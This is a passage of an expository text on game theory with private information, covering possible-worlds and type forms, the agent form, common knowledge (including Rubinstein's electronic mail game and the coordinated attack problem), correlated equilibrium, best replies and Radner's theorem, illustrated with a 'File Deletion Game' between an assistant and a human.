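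Possible worlds turn uncertainty about payoffs into uncertainty about the world in the same way. An assistant with legacy code does not know whether running it is worth 3 or −1. The assistant knows the whole function $\mathrm{PAY}$ and is missing only the version, which determines which of the two numbers applies.

To convert worlds into types:

1. Let agent $i$'s types be its observations, $T_i = O_i$.
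2. Give each combination of types $t = (t_1, \ldots, t_n)$ the total probability of the worlds in which the agents make those observations:

$$p(t) = \sum_{w \,:\, \mathrm{OBS}(w,i) = t_i \text{ for all } i} \Pr(w).$$

3. For each $t$ with $p(t) > 0$, average the payoffs over the same worlds:

$$V(t, a) = \frac{1}{p(t)} \sum_{w \,:\, \mathrm{OBS}(w,i) = t_i \text{ for all } i} \Pr(w) \cdot \mathrm{PAY}(w, a).$$

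To convert a description by player types back into one by possible worlds, we make each combination of types $t$ with positive probability a world. Its prior is $p(t)$, its payoffs are $V(t, a)$, and agent $i$ observes $t_i$.

Converting to types applies the merging rule as many times as possible, and converting back does not undo the merging. Converting the File Deletion Game to types and back leaves it unchanged, but doing the same to the machine with two noisy sensors reduces its eight worlds to four.

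Suppose running the machine earns 10 if its state is good and loses 10 if it is bad. When agent 1 reads "good" and agent 2 reads "bad", the type form lists only the expected payoff, 9/13 × 10 − 4/13 × 10, or about 3.85. A different machine that always earned that amount after these readings would have the same type form.

Some definitions preserve the difference by keeping a hidden state alongside the observations. Garber and colleagues specify a set of states, the joint distribution of the two agents' observations in each state, and payoffs that depend on the state itself.

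### One player for each observation

Reinhard Selten suggested to Harsanyi that each type could also be treated as a separate player. Game theorists now call the result the *agent form*. In this form, the File Deletion Game has four players: an assistant with legacy code, an assistant with modern code, a human on version 1.0 and a human on version 2.0. Each chooses one action. A lottery with the original game's probabilities then selects one assistant and one human to be active, and the inactive players receive nothing. In general, an agent with $|O_i|$ observations becomes $|O_i|$ players.

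The Nash equilibria stay the same, because an agent can improve its strategy only if it can improve its action for at least one observation. A player who is active with probability 1/2 gets half the expected payoff that the agent would have after making the observation, but this does not change which action is best, because all of the player's payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number.

Splitting agents into players leaves the number of cells in the matrix unchanged. An ordinary matrix for the four players needs a cell for every combination of their actions, or 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 cells. But when the game has two agents, only one player from each side is active in any world, so a player's expected payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player on the other side.

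Howson and Rosenthal used this in *Bayesian Equilibria of Finite Two-Person Games with Incomplete Information* (1974) to show that such a game is equivalent to a *polymatrix game*, in which each player plays a two-player game with each of several others, must take the same action in all of them, and receives the sum of the payoffs. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Polymatrix Games* (Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues, 2014) gives the construction. If the two agents have $m$ and $n$ types, the polymatrix game has $m + n$ players, one for each type, and each player on one side has a matrix with each player on the other. A player's payoffs in each matrix are the original payoffs multiplied by the probability of the opposing type given the player's own type.

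Garg, Jiang and Mehta (2011), in *Bilinear Games*, arrange the same matrices as blocks of a single table, weighted by the joint probability of the two types. For the File Deletion Game, each block has weight 1/4:

| | 1.0: allow | 1.0: refuse | 2.0: allow | 2.0: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legacy: run** | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| **Legacy: ask** | 0.75 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| **Legacy: stop** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
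| **Modern: run** | −1.25 | −1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| **Modern: ask** | −1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |
| **Modern: stop** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A joint strategy picks one "legacy" row, one "modern" row, one "1.0" column and one "2.0" column. Its expected payoff is the sum of the four entries where these rows and columns cross. If the assistant runs legacy code and asks about modern code, and the human allows only on version 2.0, the sum is 0.75 − 0.25 + 0 + 1.25 = 1.75, as in the large matrix.

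The table has 24 entries, the same number as $\mathrm{PAY}$. The game with 100 worlds becomes a game with 20 players. If each pair of observations occurs in exactly one world, there are 100 two-by-two matrices, with 400 entries in total instead of a million. If some worlds share a pair of observations, they merge, and there are fewer entries.

However, the four players no longer have a common payoff. The assistant with legacy code gets only the two entries in its own row, so its payoff doesn't depend on what happens to modern code. The conversion preserves the Nash equilibria, but a search for the optimal joint strategy has to maximize the sum of all four entries rather than any one player's payoff.

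Once each type is treated as a player, methods for solving polymatrix games apply to two-player games with private information. *An Empirical Study on Computing Equilibria in Polymatrix Games* (2016) includes games in which a player's type is its number of soldiers or how much it values each hill. With three agents, the payoff in a world depends on three active players, so the total payoff is a sum of three-player tables, which generally cannot be broken down into matrices for pairs.

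### From a tree back to worlds

A tree converts directly into possible-worlds form if every agent moves exactly once and no agent sees another's action before moving. Each combination of Nature's choices becomes a world. The observation $\mathrm{OBS}(w, i)$ labels the information set that agent $i$ reaches in world $w$, and the leaves supply the payoffs.

Nature can also move after the start of a game. Li and colleagues point out that the initial draw can include the results of later dice rolls if their number and timing are fixed in advance. If the odds of a later event depend on what the agents do, and nobody observes the event before acting, the modeller can average it into the payoffs. For example, suppose two engineers each decide whether to inspect a pump, and the pump is less likely to fail if more of them do. $\mathrm{PAY}$ can then contain the expected loss for each combination of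 decisions.

The conversion fails if one agent sees what another has done. Suppose agent 2 in Matching Pennies sees agent 1's coin before choosing. Nature makes no move, so there is one world and agent 2 has one observation. But agent 2 can be in two situations, and a function from that one observation to heads or tails can't represent the strategy "copy agent 1". The File Deletion Game is an exception, because the human's choice matters only if the assistant asks. Games where agents move several times need a richer description.

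Any finite game can be converted into this form through its payoff matrix. The modeller uses a single world, gives every agent a blank observation and turns each strategy of the original game into an action. In Matching Pennies with a visible coin, this gives agent 2 four actions: heads, tails, copy and do the opposite. The payoffs are right, but the description is as large as the matrix, and the observation function no longer shows that agent 2 sees the coin.

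## Working out what each agent knows and what is common knowledge

A game in possible-worlds form has no separate entry for knowledge, because the observation function already determines it. For Chu and Halpern, an agent in world $w$ considers world $w'$ possible exactly when $w'$ is in the agent's observation cell at $w$:

$$C_i(w) = \{w' \in W : \mathrm{OBS}(w', i) = \mathrm{OBS}(w, i)\}.$$

An *event* is a set of worlds. For instance, the event "the computer runs version 1.0" contains two of the four worlds of the File Deletion Game. Agent $i$ *knows* event $E$ at $w$ if $C_i(w) \subseteq E$, that is, if $E$ holds in every world the agent cannot rule out.

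An assistant with legacy code considers two worlds possible, (1.0, legacy) and (2.0, legacy). It knows that the code is legacy, but it doesn't know that the code will work, since the code works only in the first world. The human never knows that the code will work either. But the assistant knows that the human knows which version the computer runs, because the human knows this in all four worlds.

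An agent that does not know whether $E$ holds can still give it a probability. The agent keeps the worlds in its cell, drops the rest, and rescales the prior:

$$\Pr(E \mid C_i(w)) = \frac{\Pr(E \cap C_i(w))}{\Pr(C_i(w))}.$$

For the assistant with legacy code, the probability that the code works is (1/4) / (1/2) = 1/2. An agent that knows $E$ gives $E$ probability 1. An agent that gives $E$ probability 1 also knows $E$, unless its cell contains a world outside $E$ whose prior is zero.

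Because an agent's cells never overlap, knowledge in this sense has three strong properties, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* lists as axioms. Whatever an agent knows is true, because the actual world belongs to the agent's cell. An agent that knows $E$ also knows that it knows $E$, because it has the same cell in every world it considers possible. For the same reason, an agent that does not know $E$ knows that it doesn't.

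Under this definition, agents also know everything that follows from what they know. An agent that sees a 600-digit number therefore knows its prime factors, because they are the same in every world where it sees that number. If finding the factors is the hard part of the problem, this is the wrong model. The definition also can't describe an agent that has never thought of some possibility. The Encyclopedia reports a 1998 proof by Dekel and colleagues that no standard model of this kind can.

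### Knowing what another agent knows

The worlds in which agent $i$ knows $E$ form an event of their own,

$$K_i(E) = \{w \in W : C_i(w) \subseteq E\},$$

so another agent can know or fail to know it. "Agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows $E$" is the event $K_1(K_2(E))$.

Suppose a parcel weighs 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 kilograms. Agent 1's scale shows "1–2", "3–4" or "5". Agent 2's scale shows "1", "2–3", "4" or "5". The worlds are the five weights, agent 1's cells are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5}, and agent 2's are {1}, {2, 3}, {4} and {5}. Let $E$ = {1, 2, 3} be the event that the parcel is light enough to send by drone.

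| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 reads** | 1–2 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 5 |
| **Agent 2 reads** | 1 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 4 | 5 |
| **1 knows $E$** | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| **2 knows $E$** | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| **1 knows that 2 knows $E$** | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| **2 knows that 1 knows $E$** | yes | no | no | no | no |
| **1 knows that 2 knows that 1 knows $E$** | no | no | no | no | no |

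Each of the last three rows comes from an earlier row. In the row for "1 knows that 2 knows $E$", a weight gets a "yes" if every weight in agent 1's cell has a "yes" in the row "2 knows $E$".

If the parcel weighs 1 kilogram, both agents know $E$, and each knows that the other does. But agent 1 can't rule out a weight of 2 kilograms. If the weight were 2, agent 2 would read "2–3" and could not rule out 3. If it were 3, agent 1 would read "3–4" and would not know $E$. So agent 1 does not know that agent 2 knows that agent 1 knows $E$.

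The failure depends on worlds that both agents have ruled out. When the parcel weighs 1 kilogram, each agent knows that it does not weigh 3 or 4. Deleting those worlds would produce a different game, in which $E$ held in every remaining world except 5. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, explains why such worlds have to stay. A player must take account of signals it knows it did not get, because the other players do not know which signal it got.

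### Testing for common knowledge

$E$ is common knowledge only if every sentence of the form "1 knows that 2 knows that 1 knows … $E$" is true. There are infinitely many such sentences, so nobody can check them one at a time. Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) gave a finite test, which he needed for a theorem about agents who share a prior but reach different probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Friedell had published a similar account in 1969.

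Two worlds are linked if at least one agent cannot tell them apart, and a world is *reachable* from $w$ if a chain of links leads there from $w$. Then $E$ is common knowledge at $w$ exactly when $E$ contains every world reachable from $w$.

For the parcel, agent 1 links world 1 to world 2, agent 2 links world 2 to world 3, and agent 1 links world 3 to world 4. World 5 has no links to the others. The worlds reachable from world 1 are therefore 1, 2, 3 and 4. Since world 4 is outside $E$, $E$ is not common knowledge at world 1. It is common knowledge there that the parcel weighs less than 5 kilograms, because this is true in all four reachable worlds.

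We can also use the chain to find the sentence that fails. $E$ is false at 4, so at 3 agent 1 does not know $E$. At 2, agent 2 does not know that agent 1 knows $E$. At 1, agent 1 does not know that agent 2 knows that agent 1 knows $E$. Working backwards like this from any reachable world outside $E$ gives a false sentence about what the agents know. This argument is half of the proof that the test is correct, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Proposition 2.17* uses it too.

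For the other half, let $M$ be the set of all worlds reachable from $w$. No agent's cell can lie partly inside $M$ and partly outside, because a link would then lead out of $M$. So at every world in $M$, every agent knows $M$. It follows that every agent knows that every agent knows $M$, and so on. If $E$ contains $M$, the same is true of $E$.

To find $M$, start with $w$, add every agent's cell at $w$, then keep adding every agent's cell at each new world until no new worlds appear. This always ends if there are finitely many worlds. Neither the modeller nor the agents have to go through the infinite list of sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Lewis argued in 1969 that the list should be read as a chain of implications, not as steps in anybody's reasoning.

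The test also explains what a public announcement can do. In one of the Encyclopedia's examples, three diners at a barbecue each have a clean or a messy face, which gives eight worlds. Each diner sees the other two faces but not their own. Suppose all three are messy. Then everyone knows that somebody is messy, and everyone knows that everyone knows it. But each diner links any two worlds that differ only in that diner's own face, so three links lead from "all messy" to "all clean". "Somebody is messy" is therefore not common knowledge.

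If the cook announces that somebody is messy whenever this is so, the announcement becomes part of each diner's observation and removes every link between "all clean" and the other seven worlds. "Somebody is messy" is then common knowledge in each of those seven. When all three diners are messy, each already knew that somebody was, but the announcement changes what they know about each other's knowledge.

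This kind of difference can determine what agents do. In Michael Chwe's model of collective action, which the Encyclopedia also describes, people will join a revolt only if enough others do. Each possible world specifies how many participants each person requires, and each person observes their own requirement and those of their contacts. For example, four people might each be willing to join if at least three took part, counting themselves.

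If four willing people stand in a square and talk only to their neighbours, each of them knows of three willing people, but nobody revolts. Person 1 knows that person 2 is willing, but doesn't know whether person 3, in the opposite corner, is. If person 3 were unwilling, person 2 would know of only two willing people and would stay at home. If three of the four all talk to each other and the fourth talks to only one of them, it is common knowledge among those three that they are all willing, so they can revolt in equilibrium.

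### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that a very long but finite list of true "knows that" sentences can lead to different behaviour from common knowledge. In the game, two agents each choose a safe or a risky action. The risky action pays only if there is an opportunity and both agents take it. The payoffs below fit the calculation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, with agent 1's payoff first:

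| | No opportunity: 2 safe | No opportunity: 2 risky | Opportunity: 2 safe | Opportunity: 2 risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 safe** | 2, 2 | 0, −4 | 0, 0 | 0, −4 |
| **1 risky** | −4, 0 | −4, −4 | −4, 0 | 2, 2 |

With probability 0.51, there is no opportunity. Only agent 1 finds out whether there is one. If there is, agent 1's computer automatically sends a message to agent 2's computer. Each computer automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations. Each message has probability $\varepsilon$ of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each agent sees on a screen how many messages its own computer has sent, then chooses an action.

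Let world $k$ be the world in which the two computers send $k$ messages in total. World 0 means that there is no opportunity. In every other world there is one, the first $k - 1$ messages arrive and the last gets lost. The prior is

$$\Pr(0) = 0.51, \qquad \Pr(k) = 0.49\,(1-\varepsilon)^{k-1}\varepsilon \quad \text{for } k \geq 1.$$

Agent 1's computer sends the first, third and fifth messages, and agent 2's sends the second, fourth and sixth. So agent 1 observes $k/2$ rounded up, and agent 2 observes $k/2$ rounded down. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first few worlds are:

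| World | Prior | 1 sees | 2 sees | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.510 | 0 | 0 | No opportunity, no messages |
| 1 | 0.049 | 1 | 0 | Agent 1's first message got lost |
| 2 | 0.044 | 1 | 1 | Agent 2's first confirmation got lost |
| 3 | 0.040 | 2 | 1 | Agent 1's second message got lost |
| 4 | 0.036 | 2 | 2 | Agent 2's second confirmation got lost |

Agent 1's cells are {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on. Agent 2's cells are {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5} and so on. There are infinitely many worlds, unlike in Chu and Halpern's finite games, but the expected payoffs still exist because the payoffs are bounded.

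Suppose the agents play some Nash equilibrium. Their actions follow from working upwards from the lowest observation:

1. Agent 1 sees 0. There is no opportunity, so the safe action is better whatever agent 2 does.
2. Agent 2 sees 0. The world is 0 or 1, and the probability of 0 is 0.51 / (0.51 + 0.049), or about 0.91. In world 0 agent 1 plays safe. Even if agent 1 takes the risky action in world 1, the risky action gives agent 2 only 0.91 × (−4) + 0.09 × 2, or about −3.5. The safe action gives about 1.8.
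3. Agent 1 sees 1. There is an opportunity, so the safe action gives 0. The world is 1 or 2, and the probability of 1 is 0.049 / (0.049 + 0.0441), or about 0.53. In world 1 agent 2 sees 0 and, by step 2, plays safe. The risky action therefore gives at most 0.53 × (−4) + 0.47 × 2, or about −1.2.
4. Agent 2 sees 1. The world is 2 or 3, and the probability of 2 is again about 0.53. In world 2 agent 1 sees 1 and, by step 3, plays safe. The risky action again gives at most −1.2, and the safe action gives 0.

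Every later step repeats the calculation. From step 3 on, the lower of the two worlds in the agent's cell has probability

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon} = \frac{1}{2-\varepsilon},$$

which is always more than 1/2. In that world the other agent plays safe, by the step before. The risky action would be worthwhile only if the other agent took it with a probability above 2/3. So both agents always play safe, however many messages get through, and this is the only Nash equilibrium.

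A more reliable network does not help, because the probability of the lower world approaches 1/2 as $\varepsilon$ gets smaller but never falls below it. An agent waiting for a confirmation knows that either its own last message or the reply got lost. Its own message is always more likely to be the lost one, because a reply can get lost only if the message it answers has arrived.

The event "there is an opportunity" contains every world except 0. Agent 1 knows it from world 1 on, and agent 2 from world 2 on. Agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows it from world 3 on, and agent 2 knows that agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows it from world 4 on. Each further message adds another "knows that". But a chain of $k$ links leads from world $k$ down to world 0, so the event is never common knowledge. If it were, both agents taking the risky action and getting 2 each would be an equilibrium.

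Both agents would also gain if each could commit to the risky action whenever its screen showed at least 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, agent 1's expected payoff would be about 1.71 and agent 2's about 1.90, compared with 1.02 each in the equilibrium. Without commitment, the plan fails because agent 1 would rather play safe on seeing exactly 1, which gives agent 2 a reason to play safe on seeing 1, and so on for higher numbers.

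The automatic confirmations make agent 1 hesitate. If agent 2's computer sent none, agent 1 would know only that there was an opportunity and that its single message had a 90% chance of arriving. If agent 2 took the risky action on receiving the message, as it would want to, the risky action would give agent 1 an expected payoff of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4.

Rubinstein calls the example paradoxical, and it is hard to believe that people would still play safe after a hundred confirmations. The derivation requires agents to follow every step of the argument and to expect each other to do the same. It does not depend much on the details of the messages. *Faulty Communication* extends the conclusion to more realistic message timing and to groups of more than two who meet publicly, but never all at once.

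### The coordinated attack problem

Rubinstein's game is closely related to the coordinated attack problem, which is folklore in distributed computing and which Halpern traces to Gray's work in 1978. Two generals camp on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, and a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or captured. One general sends "let's attack at dawn", the other sends back a confirmation, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on. The problem is to work out how many messages they need.

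No number of messages is enough if the plan must guarantee that neither general ever attacks alone. Let world $k$ again be the world in which the generals send $k$ messages and the last gets lost, and suppose that both attack in some world $k$ above 1. The general who should have received message $k$ can't tell this world from world $k - 1$, in which that general's own last message got lost. So that general also attacks in world $k - 1$, and by the guarantee the other general must attack there too. Repeating the argument shows that both attack in world 1, where the second general has received nothing. But the generals have no plan to attack without a message, so neither can attack in any world.

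Halpern states the general result in terms of common knowledge. When the generals attack, it must be common knowledge that they are attacking. But if messages can be delayed indefinitely, it can never become common knowledge that even one message has arrived.

The original problem has no payoffs or probabilities. Halpern defends leaving out the probabilities by arguing that message loss in real systems often comes from congestion, whose probability is extremely hard to estimate. Without probabilities, a single possible world in which a plan fails is enough to rule it out. Letting agents accept some risk of failure doesn't necessarily help, since Rubinstein's agents do so and still fail to coordinate.

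### Worlds and Aumann's states

Aumann's states include the players' actions, and Chu and Halpern's worlds do not. A version of the game of Chicken from Aumann's 1987 paper shows what difference this makes:

| | Yield | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Dare** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Aumann's solution has three equally likely states: both players yield, only player 1 dares, or only player 2 dares. Each player knows its own action but may not know the other's. When player 1 yields, player 2 is equally likely to yield or dare, so yielding gives player 1 an expected payoff of 4, while daring would give 3.5. When player 1 dares, player 2 certainly yields, so player 1 gets 7 instead of 6. The same holds for player 2. Each player therefore does the best it can in every state, and the expected payoff is 5 each. Aumann calls this a correlated equilibrium.

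The possible-worlds form also has three equally likely worlds, but they contain only advice. A mediator privately tells each agent "yield" or "dare", and never tells both to dare. Each agent has four strategies: obey, do the opposite, always yield and always dare. Both obeying is a Nash equilibrium, with the same expected payoff of 5. Agents can disobey in every world, whereas Aumann's states contain no disobedience.

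Aumann argues that including a player's action in the state does not take away the player's freedom to choose. He says the model is written from the point of view of an outside observer who does not know what the players will choose. Including the action only expresses the other players' ignorance of it.

A modeller can turn worlds into states of this kind by fixing a joint strategy and adding to each world the actions the strategy prescribes there. In the dispute between the two agents who can fight or yield, "agent 2 fights" is not an event until the joint strategy is fixed, so it makes no sense to ask whether agent 1 knows it. If agent 2 fights only when strong, the event contains only the world "strong", and agent 1 gives it probability 1/4. If agent 2 always fights, the event contains both worlds, and agent 1 knows that agent 2 fights.

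This conversion uses the same joint strategy in every state, so the strategies are common knowledge. Aumann's framework can also describe players who are unsure which strategy another player is following. Halpern gives an example with two states in which the players use the same strategies, but player 2 knows player 1's strategy in only one of them.

Pacuit and Roy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* similarly distinguishes Bayesian games from the study of what players believe about each other's choices. In a Bayesian game, by convention, all uncertainty stems from uncertainty about the payoffs, and everyone chooses optimally given their information. Modelling a player who suspects another of acting irrationally requires states that include actions or strategies.

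### Where the knowledge comes from

Halpern's complaint about the rings in a game tree also applies to Aumann's model, in which the modeller divides the states into cells by hand. Neither method requires the modeller to say what makes the nodes or states indistinguishable. Halpern uses an example from Piccione and Rubinstein to show how this can go wrong.

In the example, chance takes a single agent to one of two points, where the agent makes a choice. If the agent reaches a second choice, it has forgotten which point it came from, so a ring surrounds the two later nodes. The agent starts with the best plan for the game as a whole, but when it reaches the first of the two points, a different plan looks better, and it seems the agent should switch.

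Whether switching would help depends on whether the agent remembers switching, which the tree leaves out. An agent that remembers can work out, at the second choice, that it must have come from the first point, so it can tell the two nodes apart and the ring is wrong. If the agent doesn't remember, the ring is right, but the agent can't rely on carrying out the new plan.

Halpern prefers to start from the agent's *local state*, which contains all the information the agent can access at a given moment. In poker, this might be the player's own cards, the bets so far, any other cards the player has seen and whatever the player knows about the others' strategies. Two situations are indistinguishable to an agent exactly when its local state is the same in both, so the information sets follow from the local states. In the forgetful agent's game, the modeller has to decide whether the local state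 includes the agent's current plan, and either decision removes the puzzle.

When each agent acts only once, $\mathrm{OBS}(w, i)$ serves as agent $i$'s local state. In a tree of the electronic mail game, a ring joining agent 1's nodes after worlds 1 and 2 would show that agent 1 cannot tell these worlds apart. The possible-worlds form also records the reason, which is that the screen shows "1" in both. If someone objects that agent 1 would also notice how long the exchange took, the modeller knows which entry of $\mathrm{OBS}$ to change.

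The observation function can still be wrong, because a modeller can produce any division of the worlds into cells by labelling the observations "cell 1", "cell 2" and so on. Such labels explain no more than a ring drawn around nodes in a game tree. The function's entries are informative only if they name something the agent could respond to, such as a reading, a message or a count. Halpern makes the same point about programming, arguing that it is much more natural to write "if you have received a message, send an acknowledgment" than to draw the whole tree, ring the nodes where the message has arrived and assign an action to the ring.

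## Finding good strategies

### Best replies

A *best reply* is a strategy that gives an agent its highest expected payoff when the other agents' strategies stay fixed. To find one, agent $i$ considers each observation $o$ separately and picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$v_i(o, a) = \sum_{w \,:\, \mathrm{OBS}(w,i) = o} \Pr(w) \cdot \mathrm{PAY}_i\bigl(w, (a, S_{-i}(w))\bigr).$$

Here $\mathrm{PAY}_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff, and $S_{-i}(w)$ is what the other agents do in world $w$. The sum covers only the worlds in the observation cell.

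Suppose that the human in the File Deletion Game allows the code on version 2.0 and refuses it on version 1.0. The assistant's values are:

| | Run | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legacy code** | 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 | −1/4 | 0 |
| **Modern code** | −5/4 + 5/4 = 0 | 5/4 | 0 |

The best reply is to run legacy code and ask about modern code, for an expected payoff of 1/2 + 5/4 = 7/4.

The agent's expected payoff is the sum of $v_i(o, S_i(o))$ over all observations. Each term contains only one entry of the strategy, so an agent does equally well whether it plans ahead or waits until it has made its observation. With ten observations and two actions, the agent has 1,024 strategies but has to compare only ten pairs of numbers.

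When several agents choose their strategies together, each term depends on entries from more than one strategy. The problem then no longer splits up this way, so finding the best joint strategy can be hard.

A best reply can also differ from acting on one's own best guess. *Decentralized Stochastic Decision Problems and Polynomial Optimization* (Cogill and Lall, 2005) describes two detectors that each get one of ten possible readings and have to name which of four hypotheses is true. The aim is for at least one to be right. If each detector names the hypothesis most probable given its own reading, they succeed with probability 0.62, while the best joint strategy succeeds with probability 0.77. In that strategy, the second detector never names the first hypothesis, even though it is the most probable before any readings. The first detector already covers that hypothesis, so the second helps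 more by naming others.

### Why a common-payoff game has an optimal joint strategy

A finite common-payoff game has finitely many deterministic joint strategies, so at least one of them has the highest expected payoff. The File Deletion Game has 36, and their highest expected payoff is 7/4.

When agents share a payoff, no randomized joint strategy does better than the best deterministic one. Garber and colleagues show how to turn any randomized joint strategy into a deterministic one that is at least as good. They replace each agent's part in turn with a deterministic best reply to the others, and no replacement lowers the shared payoff.

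The optimal joint strategy is also a Nash equilibrium and Pareto optimal, since no change could give any agent more.

### Worse equilibria in the File Deletion Game

The converse is false: a Nash equilibrium of a common-payoff game need not be optimal. Here are three equilibria of the File Deletion Game:

| Assistant, legacy code | Assistant, modern code | Human allows on | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
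| Run | Run | Both versions | 1/2 |
| Ask | Stop | 1.0 only | 3/4 |
| Run | Ask | 2.0 only | 7/4 |

In the first, the assistant never asks the human, so changing the human's strategy makes no difference. With legacy code, the assistant gets 1/2 if it runs the code or asks, and 0 if it stops. With modern code, all three actions give 0. Neither agent can therefore gain by changing only its own strategy.

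In the second, the assistant asks the human only about legacy code. Allowing it adds 3/4 on version 1.0 and subtracts 1/4 on version 2.0, so the human should allow it only on 1.0. If the human does this, the assistant gets 3/4 from asking about legacy code, compared with 1/2 from running it. With modern code, the assistant gets 0 if it runs the code or stops, and −5/4 if it asks. Again, neither agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

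In the third joint strategy, the assistant asks the human only about modern code, which loses 5/4 on version 1.0 and gains 5/4 on version 2.0. The human's best reply is therefore to allow it only on 2.0, and the table of the assistant's values above shows that the assistant's strategy is also a best reply to the human's. Garber and colleagues identify this joint strategy as the game's only optimum.

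A question means that the code is legacy in the equilibrium worth 3/4, and that it is modern in the optimal one. In both, each agent's strategy is right given what the other takes a question to mean, but the second convention is worth more.

An obvious way to search for a good joint strategy is to let the agents take turns switching to a best reply, changing only if they gain. The search has to end, because each change raises the common payoff and there are finitely many joint strategies. It ends at a Nash equilibrium, but which one depends on where it starts. Suppose the human moves first:

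| Assistant's initial strategy (legacy, modern) | Human's best reply | Search ends at |
|---|---|---|
| (run, ask), (ask, ask) or (stop, ask) | Allow on 2.0 only | 7/4 |
| (ask, run) or (ask, stop) | Allow on 1.0 only | 3/4 |
| (run, run), (run, stop), (stop, run) or (stop, stop) | Any | Depends on the human's initial strategy and on ties |

Agents can easily leave the equilibrium with payoff 1/2 if they sometimes make changes that don't lower the payoff. The assistant can switch from running modern code to asking about it, which leaves the payoff at 1/2. The human can then raise the payoff to 7/4 by refusing on version 1.0.

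At a payoff of 3/4, changes that leave the payoff the same don't help. The only one is for the assistant to run modern code instead of stopping. The assistant still asks the human only about legacy code, so the human's best reply stays the same. Both agents have to change their strategies to reach the optimum, and if they change one at a time, the payoff must first fall to 1/2 or lower.

The loss from stopping at the wrong equilibrium has no upper limit. In an example by Cogill and Lall, there is a single world, and two agents each choose 1 or 2. They get 2 if both choose 2, 1 if they differ, and $\rho$ if both choose 1. Both choosing 2 is an equilibrium however large $\rho$ is.

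### Radner's theorem

Roy Radner proved in 1962 that, under certain conditions, a team cannot get stuck in this way. The actions must be real numbers, or lists of real numbers, such as prices or quantities. Sanjari and Yüksel (2018), in *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams*, state the theorem for costs. For payoffs, it becomes: a joint strategy is optimal if

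1. with probability 1, the world is one in which the common payoff is a concave and differentiable function of the joint action;
2. the expected payoffs of all joint strategies have a finite upper bound;
3. the expected payoff is *locally finite* at this joint strategy, which roughly means that small enough changes to it keep the expected payoff finite;
4. the joint strategy is *stationary*: its expected payoff is finite, and for each agent and observation, the derivative of the expected payoff with respect to that agent's action is zero.

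A function is concave if its value at any point between two joint actions is at least the corresponding weighted average of its values at the two ends. A concave function of two variables may look like a single hill, but it can't have two peaks with a valley between them.

The proof is short when there are finitely many worlds, because a joint strategy is then a finite list of numbers, one for each agent and observation. The expected payoff is a weighted sum of concave functions of that list, so it is concave. Stationarity means that all partial derivatives of the expected payoff are zero, and a differentiable concave function is at its maximum wherever that happens. In a Nash equilibrium, each agent's action is the best for each observation. If the actions can be any real numbers, these derivatives are therefore zero and the equilibrium is optimal.

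The third condition matters when there are infinitely many worlds. Sanjari and Yüksel note that it fails in some applications and that Krainak, Speyer and Marcus later replaced it with a weaker one.

An example with one world shows why the other conditions are necessary. Two agents choose numbers $x$ and $y$, and both get

$$-10(x-y)^2 - (x+y-2)^2.$$

The optimum is $x = y = 1$, which gives 0. If both start at 0, they get −4. Agent 1's best reply is then about 0.18, agent 2's best reply to that is about 0.33, and both values keep climbing towards 1.

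If the agents can choose only whole numbers, they get stuck at 0, because an agent that moves alone to 1 lowers the payoff from −4 to −11. They also get stuck if they can choose any real numbers but the payoff is $-10|x-y| - |x+y-2|$. This function is concave and has the same optimum, but it isn't differentiable where $x = y$. If one agent alone moves away from $x = y = 0$, the first term falls by more than the second can rise.

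Randomizing turns a choice between two actions into a choice of a real number, the probability of one of them, but this does not make Radner's theorem apply. In Osborne's game, two players get 1 each if both choose B and 2 each if both choose C. If they choose B with probabilities $p$ and $q$, each player's expected payoff is $pq + 2(1-p)(1-q)$. Both derivatives are zero at $p = q = 2/3$, where the expected payoff is only 2/3. The function is not concave in $p$ and $q$ together, because along the line $p = q$ it is higher at both ends than in the middle.

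Some problems have no natural continuous version. De Waal and van Schuppen (2000), in *A Class of Team Problems with Discrete Action Spaces*, were interested in networked computers that each decide whether to run a task locally or send it elsewhere. For whole-number actions, they replace convexity of the cost with a related condition called multimodularity. They study two agents and three equally likely worlds, where agent 1 cannot tell worlds 1 and 2 apart and agent 2 cannot tell worlds 2 and 3 apart. There can still be several equilibria, but their procedure gives the direction in which to look for the optimum from any of them.

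### Conflicting payoffs

If the agents' payoffs differ, there may be no joint strategy that is best for everyone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent does best if it finks and the other stays quiet. Three of the four outcomes are Pareto optimal.

A modeller who looks for the highest total payoff has to judge that one unit to agent 1 counts as much as one unit to agent 2. The highest total here is 4, when both stay quiet, but the agents would still have reason to fink.

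When payoffs conflict, players who take turns switching to their best replies may also never stop. In Matching Pennies, whenever the loser switches, the other player starts losing and has a reason to switch next.

### The CHSH game

So far, each agent's action has depended only on its own observation and perhaps on its own random choices. But the agents might also share a list of random numbers or a pair of quantum particles. The tuple does not specify which of these they share, although what they share can change the highest expected payoff.

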